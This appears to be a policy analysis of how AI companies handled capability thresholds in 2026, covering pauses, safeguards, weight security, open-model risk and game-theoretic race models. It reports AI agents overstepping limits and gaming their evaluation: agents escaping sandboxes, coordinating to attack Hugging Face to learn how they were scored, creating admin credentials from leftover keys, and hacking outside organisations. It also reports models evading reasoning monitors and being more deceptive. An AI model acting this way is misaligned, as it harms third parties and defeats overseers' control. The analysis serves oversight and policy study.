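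When OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that its Astra model had Critical abilities, it announced stronger controls than it had used at the High level. They included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts the model.

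OpenAI's August announcement contains no figures for how well any of these measures work. Without a measure like Anthropic's count of hours per jailbreak, outsiders can't judge how much safer the added layers of protection make the model.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its filters. RAND's 2024 scale for weight security has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to keep out.

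| RAND level | Attackers the company can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible". A company that says its weights are secure therefore has to say against whom.

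The security half of ASL-3 covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets at once. It excludes states that target Anthropic in particular and, since the revision of May 2025, sophisticated insiders, so it covers only part of RAND's level 3. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet the ASL-3 standard and reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles. An employee who wants access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and access expires automatically.

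Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a control it considers more experimental than its others. The limit works because the weights are so large. In a hypothetical example, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second. The security team would then have a much better chance of noticing the theft. Anthropic described its first version as preliminary and hoped to lower the limits over time.

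Karnofsky thinks the effort was a good bet, but that Anthropic would probably meet its standard without the limits on outgoing data. He also worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Anthropic hires outside experts to try to break in, but its account of the ASL-3 measures doesn't include their success rates, so there is less evidence on theft than on jailbreaks.

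Anthropic left out determined states because it expected tests to confirm that a model at this level would not add much to the harm a state could already do. That reasoning makes sense for a model whose main danger is helping novices with known weapons, but not for one that can design new weapons or automate AI research, because almost any state would want such a model. Karnofsky saw no way to secure models of this second kind in time without something like a pause.

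Weight theft is therefore the clearest case in which mitigations cannot replace a stop. A company that accepts RAND's finding and believes the theft would be catastrophic has to wait to create the weights until it can protect them. Even if the states most able to steal a model are also the most able to build one, theft could still save them years of work.

### Why filters fail once the weights are public

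Most of the safeguards described so far run on the developer's computers. The classifiers sit between the user and the model, the monitors check the company's records, and the company decides who gets an account. A person who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own machine bypasses all of these. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them with further training. For this reason, Anthropic wrote in its ASL-3 standard that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the required red-team tests. The developer can't recall copies it doesn't control or fix jailbreaks in them.

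In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without resistance. Its lack of skill limited the danger. TechInformed reported that it scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged about 76 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models reached it in 20 on average.

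The agencies had turned off the American companies' safeguards for the comparison. Members of the public would therefore get much less help from these companies' models than the testers did, but about the same amount from Kimi K3.

A developer that wants to publish weights can still make the model less capable before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, then compared the model with a version trained on the full data. Moonshot's own test involved exploiting real software flaws.

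| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, the released model solved well over twice as many as its predecessor. It kept most of its improvement without the cyberattack material, probably because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at finding and exploiting bugs. A developer can't remove that ability without ruining the product.

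Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what freely available models could do, which is more modest than making the model safe. By its own figures it succeeded, because the version without mitigations would have surpassed DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. This marginal standard carries the usual danger of risk creep, because each developer can stay just behind the best open model while that model keeps improving.

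Removing data may work better in biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is specialised enough to cut out without harming much else. But Moonshot's result concerns hacking, and it gives little reason to think that a developer can publish the weights of a very capable model and still control that risk. The realistic alternative to accepting the danger is to withhold the weights, and a company that does so can still offer the model through its own servers.

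### Misaligned behaviour

Misuse filters don't help when the danger comes from the model itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic combined the inability argument with claims about its models' motives and its own safeguards. It considered its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did have such misalignment, it judged its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

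METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

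The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, their reasoning complicates the case for continuing with mitigations. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, its developer is still relying on the inability argument, which each stronger model weakens, and hasn't yet had to rely mainly on mitigations.

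Mitigations that rely on monitoring may be becoming less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

Anthropic's own assessment has also become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company called the risk from its July 2026 models low. The change in wording is small, and the two reports did not use identical methods, but the change is in the direction one would expect as the models gain abilities.

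No experiment on misalignment is comparable to the one in which 339 people attacked the misuse filters. A red team can imitate a terrorist fairly well, but nobody knows what a dangerously misaligned model would be like, or whether a model trained to imitate one would resemble it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

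A company could fairly argue for continuing with present models because the risk is low today, as METR's reviewers agreed, and it can keep improving its methods while the risk stays low. This argument does not justify a promise to continue with all future models, because the company would need evidence about safeguards that it does not yet know how to collect.

### Harm during training and testing

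Companies designed many of their safeguards for deployment, assuming that a model becomes dangerous when outsiders can use it. In 2026, some of the harm came before deployment. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was undergoing a test, so filters on public users could not have stopped it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, especially as risks now appear during development.

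During a cybersecurity test, AISI gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside the task. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI promised to make before resuming them. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

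AISI combined a stop with mitigations. The pause prevented further harm while staff worked on the controls, and it had a definite end because it would lift once they were in place. AISI had an easier decision than a company would, because it had no product to launch. It also stopped only some of its tests, which cost far less than halting the training of a new model.

The episode also shows a problem with relying on tests to decide whether a model is safe. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, so the test becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. Isolation and monitoring, such as OpenAI's controls for Astra, can reduce the danger, but they have to be in place before anyone knows how capable the model is.

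### How much a stop would add

A stop by one company is least effective against misuse, because attackers can switch to another model. AISI found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A company that withheld a powerful hacking model might therefore keep similar abilities from criminals for only about half a year.

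Filters have the same limitation. If an open model is just as capable, an attacker has no reason to spend 50 hours on a jailbreak. But if a company releases a filtered model instead of stopping, defenders can use it during those months. For a closed model whose main danger is misuse, good filters can prevent much of the harm that a stop would prevent, while giving up much less. Even imperfect filters can do this, because many would-be attackers will give up, make mistakes or attract attention while looking for a way around them.

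The objection that rivals will carry on is much weaker when the danger comes from the company's own model. If a model attacks someone's systems during a test, the company could have prevented the attack by stopping. Other developers may have accidents too, but those would be additional accidents, whereas people denied one company's chatbot can use a rival's instead. Theft is similar while a model is well ahead of anything its thieves could build or download. A company with excellent misuse filters could therefore still have good reason to stop training, because it can't yet show that its mitigations would work against the most capable thieves or a seriously misaligned model.

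## What companies did when their models reached or neared a threshold

OpenAI halted some of its AI training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and about four weeks in the autumn. Both halts followed incidents in which its models escaped the environments meant to contain them. Nearing a capability threshold had a smaller effect. When OpenAI found in August that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and released the model 27 days after announcing the finding.

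### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to complete ExploitGym, an evaluation OpenAI was using to measure whether models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

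According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model did more to drive the intrusion. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, so a promise to halt at Critical would not have kept Sol out of the test.

After the break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards already on its public products and believes they would have prevented it. But it had not applied the same protection to its own research. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

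There were earlier warnings. Axios reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, since agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the attack, but a model from the same family had shown similar behaviour in a separate test. It found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

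OpenAI had also dealt with a smaller case. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes an internal model that could work alone for hours or days. Earlier models stopped and returned control to the user when they met an obstacle in the test environment, but this one looked for a way out and repeatedly found one. OpenAI switched the model off, fixed it and turned it back on. Pausing one model was easy and sensible, but it did nothing about other models.

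### Whether the threshold caused the August pause

OpenAI's slowdown that summer consisted of four separate holds.

| Work that OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long the hold lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in | A restricted form of code execution returned "fairly quickly", and other work resumed case by case |
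| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | It could not rule out Critical abilities | From 7 August until each piece of work met the controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need for more evidence of alignment and a safer training environment | Until 28 August |

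OpenAI has given two explanations for the two-week pause. On 18 August it named both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it said only that it had paused the training after the break-in. The second explanation fits the dates better. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have begun by 4 August, and the company did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the halt to July.

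The threshold caused OpenAI's hold on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on the model to comply with its framework's rule on safeguards during development. It acted when Critical abilities were only a possibility, earlier than a company looking for excuses would have.

Some work on Astra continued despite the framework's instruction to halt. OpenAI announced stricter controls in the same post as its finding and let work on Astra continue if it met them. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra and other cybersecurity projects were still waiting.

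It is less clear whether the threshold delayed the largest training run. The Critical rule was relevant because the run was for a future version of Astra, but OpenAI gave broader reasons and said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Meanwhile, it continued smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the newly secured environments first. This partly answers the objection that a halt obstructs safety work, because a company can choose which projects resume soonest. Even so, OpenAI wrote that the hold caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some smaller experimental runs had not restarted by 1 September.

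### How OpenAI came to release Astra

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical, and released Astra two days after the rating. The company had therefore decided that its safeguards were good enough by the time the strictest rules clearly applied, and its promise to halt a Critical model never delayed a model with that rating.

That sequence is what a well-run system of mitigations should produce, provided the safeguards really were good enough. OpenAI published several results in their favour:

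- In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, and OpenAI has classifiers to catch some of the rest.
- OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did.
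- When an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

The ExploitGym result is encouraging, but OpenAI modeled the test on the earlier Hugging Face attack. A good score shows that Astra is unlikely to repeat a known failure, but it is weaker evidence that Astra will avoid new ones.

OpenAI also disclosed that models like Astra could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the models to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But OpenAI was relying on this monitoring as a backup in case the model's alignment failed. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor.

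### The September pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

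OpenAI had said in August that it designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not be enough to give a model unauthorized internet access. If this alert had the highest priority, staff also paused the activity about two hours after OpenAI's 30-minute deadline.

Within a week, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer. Condon reports that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It decided not to resume training the escaped model at all, and planned a new training run with improvements to the model's alignment.

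KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use after tightening its security and cutting frontier training off from the internet. The company announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had used its strongest models to attack the new environment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by novel routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

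This pause was broader than the August one and lasted twice as long, although OpenAI tied it to an escape rather than a capability threshold. Before ending it, OpenAI had to validate specific repairs and then test them with attacks, a more concrete condition than anything in its framework. But OpenAI set that condition itself and decided when it had met it.

OpenAI later set a much shorter limit for stopping a model. Its mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November account of its safeguards. The work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

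### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

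OpenAI's framework set no minimum score on alignment tests, so the decision depended on the company's judgment. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date. Evidently, a developer can't assume that a model's successor will behave as well, and the evidence that justified releasing one model may provide little support for releasing the next.

This is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model because of how it behaved, though OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only weeks for a newer model, and the decision did not require the company to stop developing the Astra line. The decision would have been much harder if OpenAI had had no prospect of a better-behaved successor.

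In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI could have made the opposite decision on the same test results without clearly breaking its published rules, which supports his argument.

In its November account, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the August delays to Astra are consistent with that. But these delays lasted weeks and ended when OpenAI had made specific repairs or trained a better model. They don't show what the company would do about a problem that took years to solve.

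### Restricted releases and incidents elsewhere

On 1 September, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and limited a second model, Mythos 5.1, to selected organizations. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, compares this with OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from most users. If Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5.1 because of hacking, no threshold in its policy required it to, because Anthropic had dropped the policy's cybersecurity category in February.

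Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A restricted release helps with both aims, because the company can sell the model to approved customers and point to the restriction as evidence of care. Such a release is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if caution meant giving up all revenue from the model.

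Anthropic took a similar course with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding safeguards and releasing the model. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, it was still working out how to respond.

Models from Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, attacked real systems during tests. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, according to TechSpot. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta attributed this to an independent testing company's error in configuring the test.

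Meta's explanation may be right, but it doesn't make the model less capable. Meta's April framework covers dangers during development, and a model that hacks an outsider when a contractor makes a mistake should at least be considered for closer study.

Google DeepMind's conduct is harder to judge from outside because its framework lets training continue past a critical level as long as the weights are secure. After a model crosses that level, the company could improve security and write a new safety case without any pause or delay that the public would notice.

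### When companies rewrote their rules

Critics suspect that companies rewrite their rules when the rules begin to constrain them, while companies say the changes reflect what they learned from using the rules. Comparing the main revisions with the state of each company's models at the time gives some support to both views.

| Date | Revision | How near the company's models were |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI replaced its 2023 rules | Two months later, its models were approaching the High threshold in biology |
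| May 2025 | Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | It applied ASL-3 for the first time later that month |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ended its pause commitment and dropped its lower threshold for AI research | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out a crossing of that threshold was increasingly difficult |
| April 2026 | Meta replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations" | Uncertain, though it disclosed a hacking incident in August |
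| August 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework | Eleven days earlier, it had said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |

Four of the five revisions came within about two months of a model nearing the relevant threshold. Both explanations predict this timing, even though it looks suspicious. A company has little reason to study a rule's details while its models are far below the threshold, and it learns most about whether the rule is workable when it first has to apply it.

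What a company changes in a revision is better evidence of its motive than the date of the revision. A company trying to escape a rule would likely remove the requirement that is about to constrain it, while one that is learning would sometimes make its rules stricter, especially where an accident has exposed a weakness.

Anthropic's February revision fits the critics' explanation best. It removed both a threshold that its newest model was approaching and the duty to pause, and Karnofsky defended it partly by arguing that Anthropic would soon be unable to comply. The two explanations are nearly the same here, since Anthropic had learned that the rule was going to constrain it. But it could have kept the rule and prepared to pause. The company did keep its ASL-3 safeguards, which it already knew how to provide.

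By contrast, OpenAI mostly tightened its safeguards in August, before it wrote a new framework. It extended monitoring to previously unmonitored research, strengthened the isolation of its models and asked for more evidence of alignment before its largest training run. In October and November it made further changes to address the failures of 20 September, including the failed shutdown. This is good evidence that the company was learning, though it had to relearn some of what it had learned earlier.

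OpenAI's explanation for replacing the framework is less convincing. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original version, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that could hack autonomously. But those are the systems that its Critical threshold describes. OpenAI had predicted the ability quite well but had failed to decide in advance which safeguards it would need. If it had chosen those safeguards in 2025, it would have had less to improvise.

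Axios reports that OpenAI presented its August measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the break-in. One test will be whether the finished framework keeps the instruction to halt development at Critical. If OpenAI removes it and leaves its September proposal for training runs as only guidelines, the critics will have a second strong case.

Meta's revision doesn't clearly support either side. The hacking incident became public about four months after the revision, so it can't show that Meta's models were near the critical level in April. Meta also made it easier for a model to count as dangerous in most of its scenarios, which would be odd if its only aim were to escape the rules.

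OpenAI's pauses point to a weakness in the critics' explanation, because companies sometimes stop when no published rule clearly requires it. They also point to a weakness in the companies' explanation, because nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from its own judgment and how much from knowing that others were watching. By September, as Condon notes, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

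### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told Axios that AI's power was outgrowing people's ability to control it dangerously fast. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

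Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, and those who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from the report how common these doubts are. But its description of models that are hard to contain matches what OpenAI had already disclosed about July and September, and the sources were better placed than the public to know whether the problems had gone away.

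Employees were also debating whether their companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. In response to the report, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because the model that contributed most to it had never been released. A company could withhold every dangerous model from the public, as many halt commitments require, and still use those models to do research and build their successors.

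## How each approach affects competition between developers

A commitment influences competitors only if they believe it. A promise to stop is especially hard to believe, because the company gets much of the benefit upfront but makes most of the sacrifice later, when it has to stop.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

Promising to stop at a threshold helps a developer recruit people who worry about safety. It also reassures governments and may persuade rivals to make the same promise. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already received these benefits, so it has less reason to keep the promise than it had to make it.

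Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to live on a flood plain, so its best policy is to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But people know the government will want to protect any houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government builds the defences. The government may have meant what it announced, because its best choice changed once the houses were built.

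One remedy is to make the promise hard or impossible to break. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by limiting their own future choices. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it shows its enemy that it can't retreat.

A company's promise to add mitigations is easier for rivals to believe than a promise to stop, provided that outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. Suppose that stopping would cost a company $20 billion, while breaking its promise would cost $5 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill. Rivals will expect it to break the promise. If it had instead promised mitigations costing $500 million, they would expect it to keep its word, because breaking it would still cost $5 billion.

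Anthropic's old policy made it harder to change course, since Karnofsky needed about a year to get it revised. That delay was a real obstacle, but a minor one compared with a pause that might have lasted for years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he doesn't believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A rival that agrees has no reason to change its plans when another company publishes one.

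### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that has crossed a capability threshold and must choose whether to stop or continue with mitigations. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and safety.

| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both continue | 1 each | 1 each |
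| Only one continues | 4 for the one that continues, 0 for the other | 3 for the one that continues, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both developers therefore continue and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both stopped.

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. In this game, continuing alone is worth less than stopping together, perhaps because even one unsafe model is too dangerous, so each developer wants to stop if it expects the other to stop. If A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 4*q* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. A therefore does better by stopping if *q* is above 50 percent.

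The next table shows what happens if A makes a promise and B believes it.

| A's promise | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| To stop whatever B does | B continues. A gets 0 and B gets 4 | B stops. Both get 4 |
| To stop unless its mitigations are adequate | B continues. A gets 0 if it has to stop and 1 if it doesn't | B stops if it thinks A is more than 50 percent likely to stop |
| To stop if B stops, in a way B can verify | B stops. Both get 3 | B stops. Both get 4 |

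If A promises unconditionally to stop, B can win the prisoner's dilemma outright by continuing. In the stag hunt, the same promise assures B that it can safely stop too, and A then has no reason to break it, because continuing would give A a payoff of 3 instead of 4.

Under a mitigation rule, B can't be sure whether A will judge its own safeguards adequate. Good mitigations can also make stopping less attractive. If they raised the value of both developers continuing from 1 to 2 in the stag hunt and changed nothing else, B would have to be more than two-thirds sure that A would stop before stopping itself. A mitigation rule may therefore do little to slow other developers, though that may be acceptable because the race would be less dangerous.

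The conditional promise works in both games because B can no longer continue while A is stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, A would be tempted to restart once B had stopped, so B needs a way to check on A's training and respond if A cheats. If each developer promises to stop only if the other does, both can keep their promises by continuing forever, so they need to agree on a date or event at which both will stop.

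If a third developer, C, never stops, a promise to stop only if everyone stops will never take effect. A and B could still stop together, but C might overtake them, in which case they would get nothing. If the chance of that is *p*, stopping together in the stag hunt is worth 4(1 − *p*) to each. Suppose a developer that continues alone still gets 3, because it stays ahead of C.

- If *p* is below 25 percent, stopping together is still worth more than 3, so A and B need only trust each other.
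- If *p* is between 25 and 75 percent, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 percent, for example, stopping together is worth 2, and each would rather continue alone for 3. They now need an agreement they can enforce.
- If *p* is above 75 percent, A and B do better by both continuing than by both stopping, and even an enforceable agreement between them isn't worth making.

### Whether the companies would stop together

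Karnofsky denies that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. His argument works only if these companies would prefer to continue even if everyone else would stop. He doesn't name them, and he allows that their attitude could change.

In a January 2026 exchange quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers fit both games, since in both the developers would rather stop together than race. They don't show whether either company would be tempted to restart once the other had stopped.

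Some of Karnofsky's critics reply that a company that declares a stop impossible helps make it so. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that developers are partly responsible for political will and should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Mowshowitz also warned that endorsing the logic of a race has consequences. He quoted the researcher known as davidad, a defender of Anthropic's change, who thought voluntary slowdowns could plausibly have led to a multilateral agreement in 2024 but that racing was the right move by 2026.

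In a stag hunt, the critics are right. If Anthropic's statement lowers company B's estimate of the chance that others will stop from 60 to 40 percent, B continues instead of stopping, even though the payoffs haven't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, or with a determined rival close behind, the statement changes little because the companies would have continued anyway.

Later events suggest that Anthropic's change did not end hope of cooperation. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Karnofsky had argued in February that the leader of a race is the most credible party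 to propose a draw. Anthropic was arguably in the lead by September, so the response is some evidence for his view. But the other companies gave up little by expressing support, and none of them had to stop anything.

### What race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models these incentives mathematically as a race between several teams to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from none, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to full, where it considers a rival's safe victory no better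 than a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the version in which everyone knows everyone's capability. In that version, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be:

1. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster.
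2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity.
3. Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses no more safety than *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80 percent.

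Armstrong and his co-authors modeled a race between AI teams and found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can information about capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. But each team in the model chooses only once, so it can't respond when a rival stops.

The models also make different assumptions about who a disaster would harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), reckless developers move faster but risk only their own progress. This gives each developer a self-interested reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker when one developer's accident would harm everyone.

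In *Racing to Ruin*, economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that observe each other and advance until they decide to stop for good. Further progress risks ending both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The firms could therefore move from something like a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as their technology becomes more dangerous.

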